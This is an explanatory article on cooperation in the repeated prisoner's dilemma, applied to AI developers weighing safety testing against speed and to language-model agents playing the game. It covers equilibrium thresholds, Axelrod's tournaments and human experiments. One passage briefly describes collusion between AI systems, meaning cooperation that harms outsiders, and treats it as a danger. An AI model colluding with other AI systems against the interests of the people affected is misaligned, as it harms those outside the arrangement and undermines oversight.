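# Cooperation in repeated games among AI agents and AI developers, and how scarcity or threats to survival break it down

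## The game, the players and the question

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, which means serving oneself at the other's expense. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who defects may face retaliation later, so cooperation can become worthwhile even for the selfish. Researchers in many disciplines have studied this repeated game since the 1950s. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), both to AI systems that play against one another and to the companies and states that build them.

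The prisoner's dilemma began as a repeated game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In his version, each of two arrested robbers does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had stayed silent.

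### Two developers and a single round

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a new AI system. Each can spend several months testing the system for dangerous faults, or skip the tests and release early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that a company facing such a choice cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the study of social effects, and defects if it lets that investment fall, typically to gain speed. The table gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second.

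| | Birch tests | Birch skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alder skips the tests | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alder skips the tests while Birch runs them, Alder reaches the market first and earns 5. Birch, which has paid for its tests and lost the customers, earns 0. Askell and colleagues point out that if both skip the tests, they hold much the same places in the race as if both had been careful, but both are building riskier systems.

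Game theorists give the four payoffs letters: T (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

The game is a dilemma because T > R > P > S. Since T > R, Alder gets a higher payoff by skipping the tests if Birch runs them. Since P > S, Alder also gets a higher payoff by skipping them if Birch skips them too. Alder is therefore better off defecting whatever Birch does, and doesn't need to know Birch's payoffs to work this out. Birch can reason the same way, so both defect and get P, which is less than the R they would have got if both had tested. In a single round, a promise to test doesn't change this unless somebody can enforce it.

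The other usual condition, 2R > T + S, matters only once the game repeats. It stops the players from beating steady cooperation by taking turns at exploiting each other. With payoffs of 5 and 0, turn-taking averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 that each earns from mutual cooperation. If T were 7, turn-taking would average 3.5, and two well-coordinated players would do best by defecting alternately. (The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows a tie, and some definitions of the game leave the condition out.)

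Real developers may not face these payoffs. T > R only if being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not, because a latecomer can borrow from the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Law can therefore remove the dilemma by lowering T below R.

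In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) put two countries in a similar position. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. They show how both countries can get stuck because neither gains by changing course alone. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which has different payoffs.

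### Strategies, equilibrium and the chance of another round

A move is one choice in one round, while a strategy is a rule that fixes the player's move in every situation the game could reach. In a single-round game, a strategy is just a move, but the number of strategies grows quickly as rounds are added. Over two rounds, Alder needs an opening move and a reply to each of Birch's two possible openings. With two options for each of these three choices, Alder has eight strategies. These include "test first, then copy whatever Birch did" and "skip the tests both times".

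A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player would gain by changing its strategy alone. In the table, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a company that switched to testing alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since a company that switched to skipping tests would rise from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for anyone, and people do not always play it. Flood and Dresher ran their experiment partly to find out whether people would play it.

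Repetition adds a continuation probability, δ (delta), which is the chance that another round follows the current one. If δ stays constant, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9. Nash noticed, in comments on a draft of Flood's report, that a fixed chance of ending is equivalent to a fixed rate of interest on future payoffs. A company that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's gives the future the same weight as a perfectly patient company with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year. δ can therefore represent either patience or the chance of survival. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game when δ is high enough, given the payoffs.

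### Two kinds of player

The phrase "AI agents" is ambiguous in this literature. It can mean AI systems that choose the moves. Today these are usually language-model agents, in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives the rules and history of a game as text and answers with a move. People also speak loosely of "AI players" when they mean developers, the companies or states that build advanced AI. A theorem about the prisoner's dilemma holds for both AI systems and developers, provided that their options and payoffs have the form of that game, but behaviour observed in one does not carry over as easily to the other.

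One reason is that the players differ. A language-model agent can finish a hundred rounds in an afternoon, while a developer makes a few major releases a year. Investors, staff, courts and regulators watch the developer, and several people with different aims may share its decisions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so an AI agent may often meet an opponent very like itself. Such an agent might reason that its near-copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate even in a single round. Alder has no such reason to expect Birch to mirror its choice.

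Two studies of the same repeated race also provide direct evidence that one kind of player is a poor stand-in for another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired human participants who each chose between Safe development and faster, riskier Unsafe development in every round. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite).

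GPT-5.4-nano's average came within two points of the human average, but the model played differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, human participants appeared in every pattern, whereas 52 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none. The best predictor of a human's move was what the opponent had just done, while the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's move was the size of its own lead or deficit.

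A model may also return a valid move without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take that test and may well track the game better. Still, the result is a reason to check that a model understands the game before inferring a strategy from its moves.

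These results don't show how a company would play. Even the human participants were individuals, with no shareholders or safety department, so their results are only indirect evidence about developers. An experiment with language models can show that a mechanism works in at least one kind of player, but claiming that it also works among developers requires evidence about developers.

### Scarcity and three kinds of threat

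Scarcity here means a fall in the resources available to the players, either in total or relative to what each needs to continue. For example, the supply of AI chips could halve, or it could hold steady while the number needed for a competitive system doubles. Askell and colleagues write that hardware, data and research talent could run short, and that a company that secures them early gains an advantage over later entrants.

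The clause about need matters because a player who cares only about its total score has no new reason to defect when all four payoffs in the table are halved. The payoffs keep their order and proportions. If, however, each company must earn 2 points a round to stay in business, scarcity becomes a threat to survival. At the original payoffs, mutual cooperation still earns both companies enough, but a company that cooperates while the other defects falls short in that round.

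Threats to survival come in three kinds, which differ in whom they strike and in whether the players' own moves affect them:

- A private threat is a danger that one player is eliminated whatever the players do. Alder may lose a lawsuit over an old contract and go bankrupt, however carefully it and Birch test their systems.
- A shared threat is a danger to all players that defection raises. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that face a common disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good and grows no less likely as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of what safety work can handle.
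- A rival threat is a danger that falls on whoever lags behind or is exploited. Birch keeps testing, Alder takes its customers, and Birch's investors leave.

These threats should affect cooperation differently. A private threat shortens the future in which a partner could repay cooperation. A shared threat gives even a selfish player some reason for restraint, because its own defection endangers it too. A rival threat makes being the only cooperator more frightening, which adds to the temptation to defect first. These are only expectations, and real situations tend to mix the kinds of threat. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by late July signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories fear where the technology is heading,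 which is a shared threat, and acknowledge that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone, which is a rival threat.

### Breakdown, and what counts as cooperation

Breakdown is a lasting fall in mutual cooperation after it has been established. Suppose Alder and Birch play twenty rounds. If both test for the first ten rounds and then hardly ever test in the same round again, cooperation has broken down. If both test for ten rounds, Alder skips the tests once, and both then go back to testing, Alder has defected once but cooperation has not broken down. If they never have a run of rounds in which both test, cooperation was never established, so it could not break down.

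Average cooperation rates do not distinguish these histories. Over twenty rounds, a pair that cooperates for the first ten and then stops has the same rate, 50 per cent, as a pair that starts cooperating in round eleven and continues to the end. The causes may also differ. In the human experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later. Some of the Unsafe play in their data may therefore come from pairs that never began cooperating, and those pairs provide no evidence about what makes cooperation break down.

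The payoffs count only the players, so cooperation between them can harm everyone else. Companies that fix prices are cooperating, in the table's sense, at their customers' expense, and customers mostly gain when that cooperation fails and a price war follows. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion and treat it as a danger in its own right. Harmful cooperation is harder to identify among developers. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can agree not to compete by cutting safety work while still competing on research. Fudenberg and Koh report critics' warnings that government action to slow AI could chiefly protect the profits of the leading firms. Whether the public should welcome a high rate of cooperation therefore depends on what the players are cooperating to do.

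### The question in testable form

These terms allow us to state the question in a form that an experiment or simulation could answer: under which values of horizon, payoffs, resources and hazard does mutual cooperation arise, last, fail and recover? The horizon is δ, the payoffs are T, R, P and S, and resources are what each player holds compared with what it needs to continue. The hazard is the chance in each round that a threat strikes, along with whom it strikes and whose moves affect it. To answer the question, a researcher has to record when mutual cooperation first becomes regular, how many rounds it lasts, whether it then falls and stays low, and whether it returns once the scarcity or threat ends.

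These quantities do not change independently. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a private threat adds a 10 per cent chance each round that Alder is eliminated. The chance that both companies meet again falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average length of the game falls from ten rounds to a little over five. If cooperation then declines, the cause may be the danger itself or simply the shorter game. A fair test would compare two games with the same expected length, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending every round. One would end for no particular reason, and the other only when the threat eliminates Alder.

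## Why repeating the game can make cooperation pay

If Birch runs the tests, Alder earns 2 points more in a single round by skipping them than by running them too. If the two companies will probably meet again, Birch can retaliate, so Alder must weigh those 2 points against what it may lose later. That loss depends on δ and Birch's strategy.

### The condition for grim trigger

The harshest way to retaliate is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for ever. Suppose Birch plays it. If Alder tests in every round, both companies earn R each time. The next round happens only with probability δ, so a payoff in it counts for δ times its value, a payoff two rounds ahead counts for δ² times its value, and so on. Alder's expected total is

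R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If Alder skips the tests now, it earns T once. Birch then defects in every later round, and the best Alder can do is defect too, for P each time. Its expected total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Alder has no reason to defect when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this into R ≥ T − δ(T − P), which rearranges to

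δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation earns Alder 30 points and defection earns 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperation earns 5 and defection about 5.7. Anything that makes another meeting less likely, including the risk that one company fails, can therefore push a cooperating pair below the threshold.

Waiting to defect later doesn't help Alder, because as long as both companies have cooperated, it faces the same comparison in every round. Birch's threat is also credible, because once both companies are defecting for good, neither gains by testing alone, just as in a single round. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect when each player's strategy remains a best response after every possible history, including those in which someone has broken the pattern. A pair of grim-trigger strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium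 whenever δ is at or above the threshold.

### Tit-for-tat and the player who alternates

A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If Birch plays tit-for-tat and Alder always defects, Alder earns T in the first round and P in every later round, as it would against grim trigger. So Alder again does at least as well by cooperating only if δ ≥ 0.5.

But Alder now has another option, because it can buy back Birch's cooperation. It skips the tests in round one, runs them in round two while Birch retaliates, skips them again in round three when Birch has gone back to testing, and so on. Alder earns 5, 0, 5, 0, with an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when

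R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this simplifies to R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the standard payoffs, that threshold is 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, Alder expects 7.5 points from steady cooperation, 6.5 from constant defection and about 7.8 from alternating. Grim trigger would therefore keep Alder cooperating at that δ, but tit-for-tat would not. No other pattern can beat the best of these three, because a tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on Alder's last one.

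Retaliation is also less credible under tit-for-tat. Suppose both companies play it at δ = 0.9 and Alder defects once. Under tit-for-tat, Birch retaliates in the next round, Alder copies the retaliation in the round after, and the two keep taking turns exploiting each other. Birch can expect about 26 points from the round in which it retaliates onward. If it tested in that round instead, both companies would test from then on and Birch could expect 30. So two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium at this δ, but not a subgame-perfect one.

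### What the folk theorem permits

Threats of this kind can support much more than steady cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. It depends on each player's floor, which is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player. In the table the floor is 1, since a company that always skips the tests earns at least that much whatever its rival does. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version in which two sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives both more than their floors. If one player deviates, both hold each other down for a set number of rounds, rather than for ever, and then return to the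 original pattern. If either fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again.

Some of these equilibria are far from fair. Suppose Alder and Birch both test in odd rounds, only Birch tests in even rounds, and any departure from the pattern leads both to skip the tests for good. Alder averages about 4 points a round and Birch about 1.5. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium. Birch keeps testing in even rounds, even though Alder exploits it, because refusing would leave it with 1 point a round forever.

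Mutual defection, the equilibrium of the single round, remains an equilibrium of the repeated game however high δ is. The folk theorem therefore shows only that patient players could cooperate. It doesn't give the probability that they will, or explain how two players with no prior understanding between them would settle on one of the equilibria.

### When the players know the last round

Both derivations assumed that another round was always possible. Suppose instead that Alder and Birch know they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten neither can be punished later, so both skip the tests. In round nine each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating brings no later benefit and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. It is called backward induction, and it works for a thousand rounds as well as for ten.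 In the ten-round game, each company ends up with 10 points when it could have had 30.

People do not play this way. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) cites several experiments with ten-round games in which participants cooperated a good deal at first and less as the end approached. One explanation is that participants are not purely selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that selfish players could produce the same pattern if one of them slightly doubts that the other is purely selfish.

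In the main model, Birch believes there is a small chance that Alder can only play tit-for-tat. In fact, Alder is selfish and free to choose its moves. If Alder ever defects after Birch has cooperated, Birch learns that Alder is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. Early in a long game, Alder gains more by keeping Birch uncertain, so it plays as a tit-for-tat player would. Birch can then expect its cooperation to be returned whichever kind of player Alder is, so it cooperates too. Near the end, too few rounds remain to make the pretence worthwhile.

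Kreps and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If we also set aside equilibria that are worse for the players than some other equilibrium, all the defection falls within a fixed number of rounds at the end. With the standard payoffs and q = 0.1, that number is 63 by their formula, so in a game of a thousand rounds the players would cooperate for at least the first 937. In a game of twenty rounds, the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation, although Kreps and colleagues point out that the true number of rounds with defection can be much smaller than their limit.

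Cooperation can last even if Birch knows that Alder is selfish, as long as Alder isn't sure that Birch knows. Alder keeps cooperating in the hope of hiding its selfishness, and Birch plays along because it profits too. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

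Whether players cooperate also depends on what they doubt about each other. Kreps and colleagues considered players who each suspect that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner. Cooperation until near the end is then one equilibrium among others, and it requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knows that one company has the ordinary selfish payoffs, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, by varying the type of irrational player people suspect, they could recover every outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless game, however small the suspicion. A small doubt can therefore explain cooperation in a finite game, but predicting cooperation this way requires a reason why players would have that particular doubt. Andreoni and Miller tested the Kreps model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and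 judged that it appears to predict behaviour well.

### Mistakes, hidden moves and more players

The examples so far assume that each player sees exactly what the other did and never makes a mistake. Grim trigger works badly when either assumption fails. If each company has a 1 per cent chance per round of skipping a test by accident, the first accident comes after about fifty rounds on average, and cooperation then ends for good. After one accident, two tit-for-tat players would take turns retaliating, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another accident changed the pattern.

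Shorter punishments limit the damage from an accidental defection. Alder gains 2 points by defecting now, then loses 2 points compared with cooperation in each later round of mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment is equivalent to losing 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points now, which is not quite enough to deter Alder. Two rounds raise the loss to about 3.4 points, which is enough. The companies could therefore agree to defect for two rounds after any defection and then resume cooperating, so an accident would lead to two bad rounds instead of mutual defection for the rest of the game.

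Cooperation is harder to sustain when moves are hidden, because a player can't tell cheating from bad luck. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that hold back output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals have produced. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much, or only that customers are buying less. If the firms ignored low prices, each could cheat without being punished. So when the price falls below a certain level, they compete hard for a while, then go back to holding output down.

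No firm cheats in this equilibrium. Weak demand causes the price wars, and the firms may know this, but they still have to fight them because otherwise cheating would pay. Alder and Birch could be in a similar position if neither can inspect the other's tests. A serious fault in one of Alder's systems might mean that Alder skipped its tests or that it was unlucky. If both companies stopped testing after such a fault, a researcher would need to see whether they started again before calling it a breakdown, because temporary punishment is part of what sustains this kind of cooperation.

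Worse information seems to reduce cooperation among people. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette, which Dal Bó summarises, players saw only a noisy public signal of what had happened, and they cooperated less when the signal was noisier.

Adding a third company, Cedar, makes it harder to punish only the offender. With two companies, Birch can punish Alder by skipping its own tests without hurting anyone else. With three, skipping tests also hurts Cedar, which has done nothing wrong and may mistake the punishment for a new defection. If Cedar retaliates, one offence can end cooperation for all three. Fudenberg and Maskin found a related problem in the theory. With more than two players, it may be impossible for everyone to hold everyone else to their floors at once, so their proof needs a way to reward players who carry out a punishment. That requires payoffs that can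 vary enough from player to player, which some games do not allow.

There is little direct evidence on how the number of players affects cooperation. Dal Bó mentions a 1963 study by Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel in which participants acted as firms choosing how much to produce. Some cooperation appeared with two firms but none with three. In his survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that the scope for cooperation in larger populations depends on who meets whom, what they know about one another, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Unlike skipping tests, fines or exclusion from a shared project can be aimed at one offender.

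### What people do when δ changes

The first experiments found only weak evidence that people cooperate more when δ, the probability of another round, is higher. In the late 1970s Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play a game that continued with a fixed probability after each round. As δ rose from 0.105 to 0.895, the share of participants who cooperated in the first round rose from 19 to 36 per cent. In their second experiment, cooperation was higher when δ was 0.5 than when it was 0.895. Dal Bó faulted both designs because participants played against the experimenter, who followed a fixed strategy, and because their earnings were not proportional to their points.

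In his own experiment, 390 undergraduates in Los Angeles played each other for money. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with δ set at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other sessions, the game lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths for those values of δ. This allowed Dal Bó to separate the effect of an open-ended game from that of a longer one. No pair met in more than one game, and he arranged the pairings so that no participant's choices could influence their later partners, even through other participants.

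Cooperation was about 9 per cent at δ = 0, 27 per cent at 1/2 and 37 per cent at 3/4, excluding the first three games at each setting, when people were still learning. When δ was 3/4, cooperation fell from 46 per cent in the first round to 35 per cent in the fourth. When participants knew that the game would last four rounds, it fell from 35 per cent in the first round to 11 per cent in the last, about the same as in a single-round game. People evidently responded to the end of the game, though they did not follow backward induction all the way to the first round.

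Dal Bó also compared two slightly different sets of payoffs, one with a grim-trigger threshold just above 1/2 and the other with a threshold just below it. At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. The threshold therefore had some effect on what people did, but even when δ exceeded it, most rounds did not produce mutual cooperation.

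Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether practice would close that gap. Their 266 undergraduates in New York each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 in every game. Each group played with one value of R (32, 40 or 48) and one value of δ (1/2 or 3/4).

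| δ | R | Grim-trigger threshold | How likely the partner must be to cooperate | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | No likelihood is enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in every group except the first. In that group, cooperation fell with practice from 29 per cent to under 6, so people learn to defect when defection is the only equilibrium. Practice had no consistent effect in the other five groups. Dal Bó and Fréchette ran fifteen sessions with these groups, and cooperation fell between the first and last games in eight sessions and rose in seven.

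The fourth column helps to explain the difference. The grim-trigger condition assumes that Alder is certain Birch will cooperate until provoked. Now suppose Alder thinks Birch might be a grim-trigger player or might always defect. With the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9, playing grim trigger rather than always defecting gains Alder 16 points against the first kind of player (30 instead of 14) and costs it 1 point against the second (it earns S instead of P in the opening round). Cooperation is worth trying if Alder puts the chance of the first kind at 1 in 17 or more. At δ = 0.6 the gain is only 1 point and Alder needs even odds. At δ = 0.51, barely above the grim-trigger threshold, it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. (The same sum, applied to a whole population, gives an invasion threshold.)

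Cooperation is called risk-dominant when it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With practice, cooperation fell from 31 to 22 per cent in the groups where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and rose from 47 to 71 per cent where it was both. Risk dominance is only a rough predictor. Cooperation was risk-dominant when the chance of another round (δ) was 1/2 and the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) was 48, but it averaged only 39 per cent.

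This also explains why S, the payoff for cooperating with a partner who defects, matters to people even though it is not in the grim-trigger condition. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016, published in a journal in 2018), pooled 15 studies with 2,415 participants. Two of the games had a δ of 0.875, far above the grim-trigger threshold for each. With payoffs rescaled so that R is 3 and P is 1, T was similar in the two games (about 3.7 and 4), but S was about 0.3 in the first and −6 in the second. By their seventh repeated game, 86 per cent of participants cooperated in the opening round under the first set of payoffs, compared with no more than 35 per cent under the second.

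Across all the studies, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when cooperation was an equilibrium, against 14 per cent when it was not. Being an equilibrium thus makes cooperation much more likely, but still not the norm. The survey therefore rejects the common assumption in economics that players will settle on the best equilibrium available. Forty per cent of the papers surveyed share an author with the survey, but it reports that the main results also hold in other researchers' data. The pattern does not hold in every type of game. In one study of contributions to a common fund, people gave no more when the end of the game was uncertain than when they knew it, although their contributions fell more sharply as a known end approached.

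The survey also suggests that the early experiments found so little effect because people had had little practice at the game. It estimates that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 13 percentage points to cooperation in people's first game and about 61 in their fifteenth. In the 2011 experiment, people were also more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. Two companies racing to build advanced AI would not get fifteen attempts, so if these results apply to them at all, the 13-point increase in first games is the more relevant figure.

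## Axelrod's tournaments and how cooperation spreads in a population

A repeated game has so many equilibria that knowing them is little help to a player who must choose a strategy without knowing the opponent's. In the late 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this choice by inviting people to write computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another.

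### The first tournament

Game theorists from five disciplines sent in fourteen programs. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes how each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ran the contest five times and ranked the programs by their average points per game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each per game, compared with 200 each if they always defected.

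Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it. Tit-for-tat can't outscore an opponent within a game, because it never defects more often than the opponent already has. It won by earning close to 600 points from most of the stronger programs and keeping its losses to the others small.

Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, not counting the last couple of rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points. None of the others was nice, and the best of them averaged 401. When two nice programs play each other, each earns about 600 points, so the eight raised one another's averages.

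The ranking among the nice programs depended heavily on how they handled a few awkward opponents. One of these, DOWNING, estimated how its own moves affected the other player's and then chose whatever promised the most points. It began by assuming that its moves had no effect, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat's prompt retaliation and equally prompt return to cooperation led DOWNING to estimate that cooperating would pay. According to the table of scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* by Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), tit-for-tat earned 597 points against DOWNING, whereas grim trigger, which never forgave those first two defections, earned 207. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.)

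JOSS played tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, JOSS first defected without provocation in round six. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round seven, JOSS retaliated in round eight, and they kept alternating defections. In round 25 JOSS defected without provocation again, and from then on both defected in every round. JOSS won the game by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

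Tit-for-tat was not the best possible entry. Axelrod had sent contestants a sample program that defected only after its opponent defected twice in a row, and it would have won if anyone had submitted it. He concluded that even experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive.

### The second tournament

Axelrod then invited entries for a second tournament and gave contestants his analysis of the first, published as *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received 62 programs from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and RANDOM brought the total to 63. Each game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after every round, so δ was 0.99654 and no program could plan for a known last round.

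In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair of strategies. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) infer from his report that the lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds.

Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, and fourteen of the bottom fifteen were not. But the sample program that would have won the first tournament came only 24th. Some contestants had concluded from the first tournament that forgiveness worked, and others that they could exploit forgiving programs. TESTER, one of the exploitative programs, defected first. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER cooperated once to make up for the defection and then played tit-for-tat. If not, it soon began defecting every other round. The sample program retaliated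 only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliated against TESTER. TESTER came 46th because it lost too many points trying to exploit programs that did retaliate.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties:

- It is nice, so it never starts a conflict.
- It is retaliatory: an opponent that defects loses by it in the very next round.
- It is forgiving, because it goes back to cooperating as soon as the opponent does.
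- It is clear, so an opponent can easily work out that cooperation is the best response.

Axelrod also simulated what might happen if people kept entering the successful programs and dropped the others. All the programs started with equal shares of a population. In each generation, a program's new share was its old share multiplied by its average score and divided by the population's average score. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the programs had almost disappeared. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. It then shrank as they died out, and was gone by the thousandth generation. Tit-for-tat had the largest share throughout. Axelrod called this an ecological simulation because it changed the shares of existing strategies without introducing new ones.

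### How many cooperators it takes

The simulation started with many nice programs that could cooperate with one another. A lone tit-for-tat player among players who always defect would lose S instead of P in the first round of every game and gain nothing in return. Suppose instead that a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and players meet at random for repeated games. The total payoffs for a game are:

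- Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat: R/(1 − δ)
- Tit-for-tat against always-defect: S + δP/(1 − δ)
- Always-defect against tit-for-tat: T + δP/(1 − δ)
- Always-defect against always-defect: P/(1 − δ)

When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it earns P − S less than a defector would in its place. When it meets another tit-for-tat player, it earns R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) more than a defector would. Tit-for-tat has the higher average when x times the gain exceeds (1 − x) times the loss, which gives

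x > (P − S) / [(P − S) + R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ)].

The right-hand side is the invasion threshold. With the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9, it is 1/17, or 5.9 per cent, the same figure as for Alder when it was unsure of Birch. If successful strategies multiply, a population with 4 per cent tit-for-tat players will return to universal defection, because those players average 9.8 points while defectors average 10.2. At 10 per cent, tit-for-tat players average 11.1 points and defectors 10.4, so the share of tit-for-tat players will grow.

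Axelrod considered a slightly different case, in which the newcomers are too rare to affect the defectors' scores but meet one another more often than they would by chance. His example was business students who learn to reciprocate and then go to work for firms that deal with each other. If p is the share of a newcomer's games that are with other newcomers, then at δ = 0.9 the newcomers average 30p + 9(1 − p), while the defectors, who nearly always meet each other, earn 10. The newcomers do better when p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

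| δ | Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | Always-defect against tit-for-tat | Share of the population needed if meetings are random | Share of internal meetings needed in a small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% | 17% |

A shorter expected future makes cooperation much harder to establish when players meet at random. If 30 per cent of a population plays tit-for-tat, cooperation would spread at δ = 0.75 but shrink at δ = 0.6, even though the players' strategies are the same. Clusters of cooperators are less sensitive to δ because defectors outside have few chances to exploit them. The share of tit-for-tat players needed for cooperation to spread also rises as S falls, which matters when being exploited can ruin a player.

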